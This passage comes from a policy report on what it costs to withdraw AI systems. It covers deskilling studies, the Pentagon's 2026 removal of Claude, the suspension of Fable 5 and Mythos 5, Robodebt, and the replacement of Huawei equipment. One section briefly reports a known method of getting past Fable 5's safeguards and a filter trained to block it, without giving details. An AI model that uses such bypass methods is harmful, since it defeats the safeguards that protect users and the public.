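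Competitive programmers show a similar pattern over a longer period. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Users who had qualified for the leading international contests, where AI is forbidden, showed no such slowdown. They may have learned from AI instead of letting it do their practice, or the contests may select people who would have improved whatever tools they used. Practice records can't easily separate these explanations.

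None of these learning experiments tests quite what a regulator needs to know. An engineer who learns less about a new library has not lost a skill they already had. Failing to learn matters a great deal for junior staff, because a hospital may one day need them to do work they have only ever seen AI do. It is less relevant to a doctor who summarised records for 20 years before the model arrived.

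Some of the deficit may also be a loss of patience, which could be much easier to restore. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a reading test with 168 participants, about half of whom had AI at first and then lost it for the last three questions. They answered 76% of those questions correctly, compared with 89% for people who had never had AI, and they skipped more of them. People who have just lost AI help may not feel like trying, though a nurse with a patient waiting would have a stronger reason to try.

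There is very little evidence on how fast skill returns. Contractor and Reyes tested people again after a week, but to check whether a gain had lasted. Italian novices' output had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, but they had ChatGPT back, so this doesn't measure how they relearned to work alone. The Norwegian doctors did up to 260 examinations each in the last phase, so poor results in the first two weeks might not show in the average. Researchers could measure how fast skill returns by testing the same people on the first day without AI, and again after a week, a month and three months. This would also help test Lambiotte's assumption that AI becomes harder to leave the longer people use it.

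### Attachment to a model

People can object to losing a model even when a newer one is available for the same work. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth or thought of it as a companion. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, then removed it again in February 2026.

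These users still had access to AI, so their distress came from having to switch models. Data portability would have done little to reduce it, because they could already keep their account and past conversations. They missed the way one model talked to them. Complaints on social media are a poor guide to how many users felt this way, since those who liked GPT-5 had no reason to protest. The complaints do show that a fairly small group can persuade a company to reverse a withdrawal, and a regulator might face similar pressure.

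Attachment to an AI system and practical need for it are hard for an observer to tell apart. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examined Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found signs of both, often overlapping. The distinction matters when planning to withdraw a system, because a hospital that needs summaries can use another model or hire clerks, but a person who has lost an AI companion may not accept any replacement.

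### From a short loss to a permanent one

Abandonment cost combines a one-off cost of rehiring and retraining with a loss for every year that people work without AI. A short loss of access provides an estimate of the yearly loss but almost no information about the one-off cost, because organizations don't hire staff to cover a two-hour outage or a four-day study. Most Italian firms that lost access to ChatGPT in 2023 probably didn't need to hire either, since the people who had done the work before ChatGPT were still there.

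Even the estimate of the yearly loss is likely to be wrong for a longer withdrawal, partly because people postpone work. Suppose an office receives 100 tasks a week and can do only 90 without AI. After four weeks it has 40 tasks waiting, which it can clear soon after the AI comes back. If the withdrawal lasts a year, the backlog grows to 520 tasks, and the office still has no AI to help clear them. People also do the easiest tasks first, so those still waiting would be harder than average.

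Other errors make a short loss look worse than a permanent one. Staff who lose AI overnight have to find old forms and remember old methods. If an office produces 30% less in the first week but only 10% less by the third month, multiplying the first week's loss by 52 would exaggerate the annual loss almost threefold. A regulator who gave three months' notice could avoid some of this disruption. People who lose AI while others keep it also fall behind. Similarly, the students wanted more money to leave TikTok when their friends were staying. The Korean participants felt the pressure of falling behind after only four days.

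A general withdrawal would remove that disadvantage, but it would also remove the help people had during these shorter losses. Italian programmers, for example, could use Copilot, a VPN or code that colleagues abroad had written with ChatGPT.

These errors could roughly cancel out for firms in fierce competition, but are less likely to for a hospital or a benefits office. Such an organisation has few rivals to fall behind, can't postpone much of its work, and may by now have used AI long enough to lose some of the people who knew how to manage without it. For these organisations, withdrawal would probably be more disruptive than the evidence from Italy and from outages suggests.

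## Two government orders that removed AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice ordered the removal of AI models far more capable than the version of ChatGPT that Italians lost in 2023. In February it gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, which was already part of working military systems. In June it gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut off two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both cases are closer to what a regulator would face today than the Italian ban was, although users could still turn to another model.

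### Why the Pentagon dropped Claude

Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and in July 2025 Anthropic announced a defence contract worth $200 million. Anthropic and the Pentagon later disagreed over terms. Anthropic wanted the contract to include safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes", as Vincent reports.

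On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly afterwards, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk to national security, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic immediately. But he gave the company six months to hand over its AI services to another provider, Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports.

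The length of such a grace period roughly indicates how hard an authority thinks the system is to remove, although a deadline can also be a bargaining move. Hegseth had called Anthropic a security risk, yet he left its model in place for months, and the military kept using Claude during the conflict with Iran. He presumably judged that stopping at once would do more harm than waiting.

The courts were still considering the dispute while the Pentagon moved its systems. On 27 August a district judge in California struck down the measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate case under a different law, upheld the supply-chain designation two to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected Anthropic's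 claim that the Pentagon was retaliating for the company's views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disagreed and said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

Civilian agencies could still buy Claude in the autumn. In October the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, expanded a deal that gives them a 40% discount on Claude, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. So the case mainly concerns one department, though a very large one.

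### How long it took to leave

People who knew the systems expected removing Claude to take a long time. Eleven days before the announcement, a senior Pentagon official predicted that disentangling Claude would be very hard, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, in a report carried by WDEZ.

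The Pentagon seems to have finished sooner than the longest of these forecasts but later than its own deadline. On 10 September, a week or two after the six months ran out, Emil Michael estimated that "about 90%" had moved and said the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 11 October Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence-technology company Palantir, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If both men are right, the exit took between six and a half and seven and a half months.

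Michael didn't explain what the 90% was a percentage of. If the Pentagon had 100 classified uses for Claude, of which 90 sent it 1,000 requests a day each and the other ten sent 50,000 each, moving the 90 smaller ones would move 90% of the uses but only 15% of the requests. The 90% could also understate the share of requests moved, because Michael said that some of the best-known work had moved long before. We also can't tell from the figure whether the remaining 10% was trivial or something nobody knew how to move.

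It is also unclear how much of the seven months was due to difficulty. One Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were unsure whether to move fully to a rival or to leave in a way that would let them return quickly. Such hesitation is sensible when an order may not last, but it means the time to exit partly measures reluctance.

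Two other things helped the Pentagon move faster than most organisations would. Staff complied because, one official said, "no one wants to end their career over this", and several large AI companies wanted the work. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, and by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A provincial hospital could not expect suppliers to compete for its business like this.

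### Conflicting accounts of Maven

The most prominent system in the dispute was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies militaries with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. In March, the Reuters report carried by WDEZ called removing Claude a major undertaking and gave Maven as an example. But in September Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and Sankar's account in October agrees.

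People who knew Maven disagreed from the start about what removing Claude would involve. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it was "simple to swap out the models". Reuters' sources said that Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Both could be right if Palantir could install another model quickly but needed much longer to rebuild the workflows. When Michael described the work as moved, he did not say whether the rebuilding was finished. Different parts of the military may also have stopped using Claude at different times. By 20 March, the Marine Corps had already decided not to use it in Maven, a colonel told Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

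All of these people had an interest in how the exit was described. Michael led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the exit as painless. Sankar's company sells software that lets customers change models, and he said in the same interview that this was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Staff who liked Claude had reason to exaggerate the trouble. The disagreement matters because Maven is the best example from either order of an organisation building a model into critical work. If the Pentagon removed Claude from Maven by summer without harm, deep integration is a smaller obstacle than most people expected. A daily log of how many requests Maven sent to each model would settle the question.

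### What the Pentagon lost

Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Both could have been accurate when they spoke, because the models changed a great deal in those six months. Maven's users were comparing recent rivals with a version of Claude that many of them had probably stopped using months earlier. Measuring what the Pentagon lost would require comparing its new models with the version of Claude it could have had in September.

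Another official told Vincent that using Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed this twelvefold difference on the government's own platform, which did not allow staff to build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes, so little of the difference came from replacing one model with another.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, worried about a loss that would be harder to notice. People who have used one model for months learn which of its answers to check twice. After a switch, they may keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. User complaints wouldn't reveal this problem, because users wouldn't know what they had missed.

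The sums of money in the news mostly don't measure the cost to society of removing the models. The $200 million is the value of Anthropic's contract and leaves out the work of rebuilding and recertifying systems. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" but gave no figure. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but much of that business presumably went to its rivals, so its loss is a poor guide to society's. That loss also extends well beyond the Pentagon's own use. Capital Brief reported in early March that defence firms were already replacing Claude because they interpreted the requirements very strictly.

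### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), legal commentators called this the first use of export controls on access to a running AI model, rather than on shipments of chips or transfers of weights.

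The government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

The government restored access in stages. In late June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, more than 100 of them according to Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a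 filter to block the known method of attack. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The order in which users regained access is only a rough guide to how badly the government thought they needed it, because the order also depended on whether the government trusted them. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI systems include almost nothing on how to restore them.

The two orders overlapped for some users. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 23 June, linked a loss of access at the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, to the earlier dispute. With both orders in force, no one could have told from a change in those users' work which order had caused it.

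### What programmers did without Fable 5

The most detailed data on either removal come from GitHub, where programmers propose a change to a project by opening a *pull request*. The change becomes part of the project when somebody merges it. Claude Code can label the work with the name of the model used. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used these labels to follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, but never Fable 5.

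The developers switched within a day. While Fable 5 was first available, 82.3% of their labelled pull requests named it. During the suspension, only 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic still offered.

Their output hardly changed. Hua estimates that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence range from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers didn't open fewer pull requests either, averaging 4.8 each per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. A few prolific developers dominate the main estimate. When Hua gave every developer equal weight and included unlabelled work, the effect of access was 3.6 points and just distinguishable from zero, so a typical programmer may have lost slightly more.

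Hua asked whether test scores predict useful work, since Fable 5 had scored almost 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a programming test. A regulator can use the same figures to estimate what people lose when they go back one model. Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models in 2026 and found that merging did not increase afterward, which makes it more plausible that people lose little by going back one model.

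But the merge rate doesn't capture much of what the developers could have lost. They were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise that rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly means that the developer considered the work done. The merge rate would be the same if a developer spent three hours on a change that Fable 5 would have finished in one.

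The study also leaves out what were probably the most disruptive hours. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, and Hua excluded the weekend that followed because changes submitted then might contain code written before the switch. That makes sense for comparing two models, but a study of disruption would need to start with that weekend. Only about 7% of the developers' pull requests during the suspension carried a Claude label. For the rest, Hua could not tell whether the developers had used a rival company's agent or no agent.

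In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, 26.9% of the developers' labelled pull requests named it. This share may understate how much they had missed it, because Anthropic had just released another new model, and until 7 July subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. More than a quarter of the group's labelled pull requests also came from one developer whose custom label left out the model's name.

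The biggest limitation is that these developers had used Fable 5 for three days at most. They had no time to forget how to work without it or to build much that depended on it. Many probably went back to the model they had used the week before. Hua's results are good evidence that programmers can easily give up a new model, but very weak evidence about one they have used for two years. The results also don't cover Mythos 5, whose users probably had more to lose because they had it for security work that the public models' safeguards restricted.

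### Comparing the two removals

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Six months | About 90 minutes for Anthropic |
| Use before the order | More than a year | Three days for Fable 5 |
| Integration | Prompts and workflows built into Maven and other systems | For programmers, mostly a choice of model within a tool they already used |
| Substitutes | Rival companies' models, after testing and approval | Opus 4.8, from the same company |
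| Time to exit | About seven months, by the official account | Within a day for programmers |
| Reported loss | None to operations, according to Palantir; lost productivity, according to a contractor | No clear change in merged code |
| Who reported it | Officials, companies with an interest and anonymous staff | An outside researcher using public records |

The Pentagon took roughly 200 times as long as the programmers. Integration and security approvals must explain part of this, but the notice period might too, since an organisation with six months to leave has little reason to finish in two. If Hegseth had given the Pentagon 90 minutes, it could have stopped using Claude in 90 minutes, with interrupted work instead of delay. Time to exit is therefore of little use without a record of what stopped working in the meantime.

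Hegseth's order also differed in targeting a whole company, so the Pentagon had to give up all of that company's models and find new suppliers. The Commerce Department's order covered only two models, so users could keep their accounts and tools and switch to the next best model. If a regulator found a fault in one model, the effect would probably be similar to that of the Commerce Department's order. If a supplier went bankrupt, its customers would be in the Pentagon's position, but without six months to switch. Neither order required anyone to replace physical equipment, unlike the removal of Huawei hardware from phone networks.

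Both AI systems may have been easier to remove than average. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified, and found no sign that the system was stopped in roughly 80% of them. Authorities who stop AI systems this rarely may be choosing cases where users have alternatives.

In both cases users mostly replaced one model with another, so the evidence is about how hard it is to switch models. The Pentagon may now find it easier to leave any one supplier because it uses several companies' models, including Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights are public. But its reliance on AI in general may have grown. One official told Vincent that staff had to run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The June suspension would have been a much harder test if the government had targeted the ability that worried it instead of two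 products. If other models had the same ability, as Anthropic argued, the order would then have had to cover them too.

### Records that would have helped

In March the Pentagon ordered contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products, so it may already hold part of the most useful record. A summary of those reports could show how many systems used Claude and for what, though contractors had a reason to play down their reliance on a blacklisted supplier. For each system, a regulator would also want to know when the last request went to Claude, what replaced it (another model, a person or nothing), and how many hours staff spent on rebuilding, testing and approval. Running the same past cases through the old and new models would show whether accuracy had changed, and might reveal the unfamiliar mistakes that worried Kahn. The details would be secret, but an auditor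 with security clearance could publish totals.

For the June suspension, Anthropic could tell from its records which customers moved to Opus 4.8, which stopped sending requests and which came back in July. Finding out what those who stopped did instead would require surveying a sample of them, preferably within a week or two. The government obtained several commitments from Anthropic before lifting the controls, and could have asked for this information too.

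Regulators could have learned something about the difficulty of abandoning AI from a much smaller record. One official told Reuters in March that some Pentagon staff were searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, because they no longer had Claude. They were temporarily doing what a whole sector would have to do if it gave up AI. A supervisor could have noted in a spreadsheet how long each search took and which searches the staff decided not to attempt.

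## Earlier removals of government algorithms and telecom equipment

The AI removals of 2026 are too recent for anyone to have counted their full cost. Governments have been removing other technologies for longer, including Chinese equipment in phone networks and algorithms that accused benefit claimants of owing money. Some of these removals had published budgets and deadlines, which we can compare with what happened.

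### Cancelled government algorithms

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues collected 61 cases in which a government had paused or cancelled an automated decision system, meaning software that makes decisions for officials or helps officials make them. During 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners in several countries for examples, and searched news reports and government documents for more. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, since most governments don't publish a register of the algorithms they use.

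Only about half of the 61 systems had been in use. Governments dropped three during development and nine after a trial, and banned or suspended another 18 before they were used, many of them facial recognition systems. It is easy to cancel a system that nobody relies on yet, so these 30 cases provide almost no evidence of how hard it is to abandon one that people do rely on.

Of the systems, 32 were in policing and justice, 12 were in benefits and only one was in health. Much of this software did work that an agency could stop doing. Police can still send out patrols without predicting where burglaries will happen, but a hospital that loses its AI model still has to summarise its patients' records.

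Most cancellations had more than one cause. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of them, criticism or protest by civil society groups to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Of the cancelled systems, 31 were already in use, and 18 of those ended after a government review or a legal challenge. These counts don't include the time or money that agencies spent on removal, so they are more useful for understanding why governments stop using algorithms than how hard it is to stop.

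*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment more narrowly, as an organisation's decision to stop developing, deploying or using a harmful system, usually after complaints from below. It excludes decisions by individuals, who often can't opt out, and repairs that keep the system running. The definition suits a study of accountability, but it leaves out harmless systems that an agency drops because they cost too much. A regulator would want to know about those too, because staff must replace the system's work whether or not it was harmful.

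### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government gave up a widely used algorithm and went back to human checks when it ended the Robodebt scheme, which looked for people who had received too much in benefits. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second, the calculation gave her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight all year. She would then seem to have claimed too much while she was out of work, and would have to prove that she owed nothing.

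Redden and colleagues recount that Robodebt ran for nearly four years, despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges that made the harm clear. In November 2019 the government stopped claiming debts based on averaged income alone. Officials then had to find other evidence, such as payslips, as they had before the scheme began.

Most of the delay was in getting the government to decide. Officials already knew the older way of checking claims and could keep paying benefits while they returned to it. In Tran's terms, the government had a workable alternative all along, but the complaints did not reach anyone both able and willing to act on them.

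In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. These are costs of using Robodebt, not of abandoning it. The refunds alone come to about A$15 million for each month that the scheme ran. The cost of abandoning it was the time officials spent checking payslips, plus any real overpayments that they no longer had time to find. A regulator that counted the refunds as a cost of withdrawal would overestimate how expensive it is to stop a harmful system.

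### Huawei and ZTE in American phone networks

In November 2019 the FCC adopted a rule against spending federal telecom subsidies on equipment from companies it considered a security threat, beginning with the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. It also asked subsidised phone companies what it would cost to replace the Huawei and ZTE equipment they already had. They estimated $1.837 billion, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021). In December 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion, slightly more than the estimate.

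By February 2022 the estimate had risen to $5.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022). The FCC eventually approved costs of $4.98 billion. Some of the increase probably came from Congress raising the size limit for applicants from two million customers to 10 million and admitting some schools and libraries. The gap between the first and later figures therefore doesn't measure how badly the companies underestimated their own costs. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI if it budgeted from a survey of hospitals and then extended the order to clinics and care homes.

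Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that the FCC could at first pay only about 39.5% of the approved costs. Congress let it borrow the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, four years after providing the original money. In spring 2025 the FCC offered full funding to companies with two million customers or fewer and gave them until 8 May 2026 to finish.

Most missed that deadline. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) counts 53 of these companies' 126 projects as complete by mid-June. Thirteen were complete in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the unfinished projects received extensions, typically to 8 November 2026.

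The final cost is still unknown. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, or 30% of the approved estimates, although 42% of the smaller companies' projects were complete. The finished projects may have been small or cost less than expected, or the companies may not have claimed all their money yet.

Four companies that received more time in September had problems that a budget would not have revealed. The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) describes each of them:

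- Copper Valley Wireless, in Alaska, had removed all its Chinese equipment, but it could not bring two replacement gateways into service without help from two other organisations.
- Country Wireless, in Wisconsin, had five towers left. The towers' owners allowed only certified crews to work on them, and the crew it had booked withdrew.
- NfinityLink received replacement equipment that did not support the software protocols it needed. A new supplier wanted up to 12 months to deliver the right equipment, because data centre construction had made it scarce.
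- Velocity could not find enough mobile masts, because other government broadband programmes were creating demand for them too.

Two of these companies were competing with other buyers for scarce equipment, as the 100 insurers would compete for claims handlers. In early 2026, 35% of companies told the FCC they had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% in the previous report, and 15% said they were short of labour, up from 9%. Some of that increase may be because companies with easy projects had finished and stopped reporting. Even so, a company that budgets at ordinary prices is likely to set aside too little money.

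### Britain's longer timetable

Britain gave its phone companies much more time. In July 2020 it banned them from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020). Oliver Dowden, the minister in charge, expected the restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. He warned that a shorter timetable would increase the risk of disrupting mobile networks, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure*.

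A longer timetable also wastes less equipment. If the equipment on a mast costs £100,000 and lasts ten years, removing it after three years wastes £70,000 of its value, compared with £20,000 after eight. But a system the government considers dangerous also stays in use for longer.

Some of the interim deadlines were still too tight. The UK government had wanted Huawei equipment out of the network core, which handles calls and data, by January 2023. In October 2022 it sent legally binding notices to 35 operators and moved this deadline to the end of 2023. The government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) explains that the pandemic and supply shortages had delayed a small number of operators, whose customers might have lost service if the original deadline had stayed.

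BT missed the later deadline too, although it had moved more than 99% of its core traffic, according to Bloomberg. The rest was on its old 2G and 3G networks. Unlike the Pentagon, BT said what its percentage measured, but many customers could still have been left to move, since someone who only makes calls on an old phone generates very little traffic. The work involved transferring 30 million customers, and BT had earlier said that complying with the restrictions would cost £500 million.

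The public can't easily tell how the rest of the British removal is going. *Huawei* (Bryant, 2024), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question about progress, gives the two remaining deadlines, the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, but no figures. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, collects information on operators' progress and reports it to the government but holds no list of breaches by company, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

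### A German state leaves Microsoft

Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, is voluntarily moving 60,000 computers from the entrenched products of Microsoft and other technology companies to open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Niemeyer (2026) reports in *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* that the state wants to become independent of those companies.

The state's digital ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to make one-off investments of €9 million that year, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. At that rate, the savings would cover the investment in about seven months. Slides by the minister, Dirk Schrödter, give the €15 million as the figure for 2025, so it is unclear when the savings began.

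This comparison understates the cost of the move because it leaves out anything the state spent before 2026 and the hours staff lose while learning new programs. If 30,000 staff lost ten hours each, at €40 an hour, the lost time would be worth €12 million, more than the year's investment.

The state has replaced one kind of software at a time. The move to LibreOffice, an alternative to Microsoft Office, was about 80% complete when It's FOSS's *Hurray! This German State Decides to Save €15 Million Each Year* reported the savings. According to a paper from the state parliament, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, the administration had moved well over 29,000 email accounts since April 2025. heise online (2026) reported in September that the state chancellery had moved more than 200 staff from Windows to the open-source operating system Linux. Moving in stages lets the state fix problems in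 one program before it replaces the next, but staff have to get used to new software several times.

Disruption is much less well documented than savings. heise online mentions problems and criticism early in the move, but the ministry's savings figures don't measure them. In October 2026, ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported on a study in which 49% of state employees rated the change positively. Some of the other 51% may have had no strong opinion, and the ratings don't measure how much work was late or left undone.

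### Forecasts and results

| | Forecast or target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of US removal | $1.84 billion in 2020 | $4.98 billion approved for a wider group; final cost unknown |
| Time for smaller US companies | One year from May 2025 | 42% of projects complete after 13 months |
| Cost of UK removal | Up to £2 billion | Final cost unknown |
| Removal from UK network cores | January 2023, then December 2023 | BT had moved over 99% of traffic by the second date |
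| Schleswig-Holstein's investment in 2026 | €9 million | Final cost unknown |

The American and British governments foresaw that companies would have to buy new equipment. They were less accurate in predicting how long companies would wait for the equipment, installers and permits. The officials running Robodebt don't seem to have budgeted for refunds.

The last part of a removal can also take far longer than its size suggests. Copper Valley needed another four months to bring its last two gateways into service. If a hospital moved 95% of its summaries to a new model in the first month, the other 5% could take much longer than a day or two, because they might depend on an old database or an unresponsive supplier.

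### The removals that never happened

Like the two AI orders of 2026, these older cases may have been easier than average, because governments probably avoid ordering the removal of things they can't do without. Suppose a government uses 100 algorithms, and the difficulty of removing each one is 1 for half of them and 20 for the other half. If it removes 20 of the easier algorithms and one of the harder ones, the average difficulty of its removals is about 1.9, but the average for all 100 algorithms is 10.5. Studying the 21 removals more closely would not correct this *selection bias*.

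Some of the easiest removals are probably also missing. Redden and colleagues found their cases through experts, news reports and public documents, so they could easily have missed a council that quietly let a contract expire. Their list may therefore make removal look more contentious than it usually is, while leaving out systems that were too important to cancel.

The American telecom programme has less of this bias because the government required every subsidised company with the banned equipment to replace it, however difficult that was. But the government might not have issued the order if other manufacturers hadn't sold similar equipment.

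Researchers could reduce the bias by also studying removals that governments rejected, postponed or reversed. Britain's decision to delay its deadline for network cores is useful evidence because it shows a point at which the government judged that removal would be too disruptive.

### What the faster removals had in common

Removal seems to have been easier where the older way of working had survived. The German state of Baden-Württemberg brought in outside reviewers while it was still testing PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, and decided not to adopt it partly because of their findings. Its police presumably still had their usual methods. Australian officials could likewise go back to asking for payslips once the government had decided to end Robodebt.

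Removing a system is also easier with enough staff. Australia's benefits agency still employed people who dealt with claims, but Country Wireless had to wait for one of the few crews that could work on its towers.

A ready substitute helps less if it is in short supply. Schleswig-Holstein could install the same email software for 29,000 users without a manufacturing delay, but an American phone company might wait a year for a piece of network equipment. AI models fall in between, because a supplier can copy a model instantly but may not be able to serve everyone who wants it, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.

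Money probably mattered too. The number of completed American projects quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, after the smaller companies had received full funding. But their deadline also fell in those six months, and some of the work had started years earlier, so the increase can't all be due to the money.

These cases are too few and too different to show which of these features made removal faster. Several of these features often occur together, and they also make a government more willing to order a removal.

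## Measures that regulators could track

Past removals of AI systems left few usable records, largely because nobody had decided beforehand what to record. Regulators could decide this before the next removal. EU authorities can already order AI systems out of use, and financial supervisors collect information on how firms would leave their suppliers, but neither would show how a hospital or a benefits office would manage without AI.

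### The power to order a system out of use

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a *withdrawal*, which keeps an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from a *recall*, which returns a system to its provider, takes it out of service or disables it (European Commission, *Article 3*). If a regulator wanted hospitals to stop using a model that omits drug allergies, it would need a recall, because a withdrawal would mainly protect hospitals that had not yet bought the model. The definition of recall remained in the Act after the amendments of July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*.

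The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the main procedure. A national authority with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can itself ban or recall the system, and other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. The European Commission's *Article 83* also allows the recall of a high-risk system if its provider persistently fails to register it or supply its technical documents.

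*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot. The July amendments, published on EUR-Lex, also made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for many systems built by the same developer as their underlying model. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and some systems from police forces and banks. The AI Office can recall the systems it supervises after notifying the national authority.

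The same amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An order under Article 79 requires a breach of the Act, so authorities gained the power to recall systems before many of the rules that would justify a recall took effect.

A recall order also doesn't give a hospital another way to do its work. The deadline is fifteen working days, or three weeks, but the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. If a hospital needed that long, the authority would have to interrupt care or let the deadline slip, as Britain did with Huawei equipment. The AI Office's sole authority covers providers, while national authorities supervise most organisations that only use their systems, so the officials who order a recall may not know which hospitals have a fallback.

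### What financial supervisors already require

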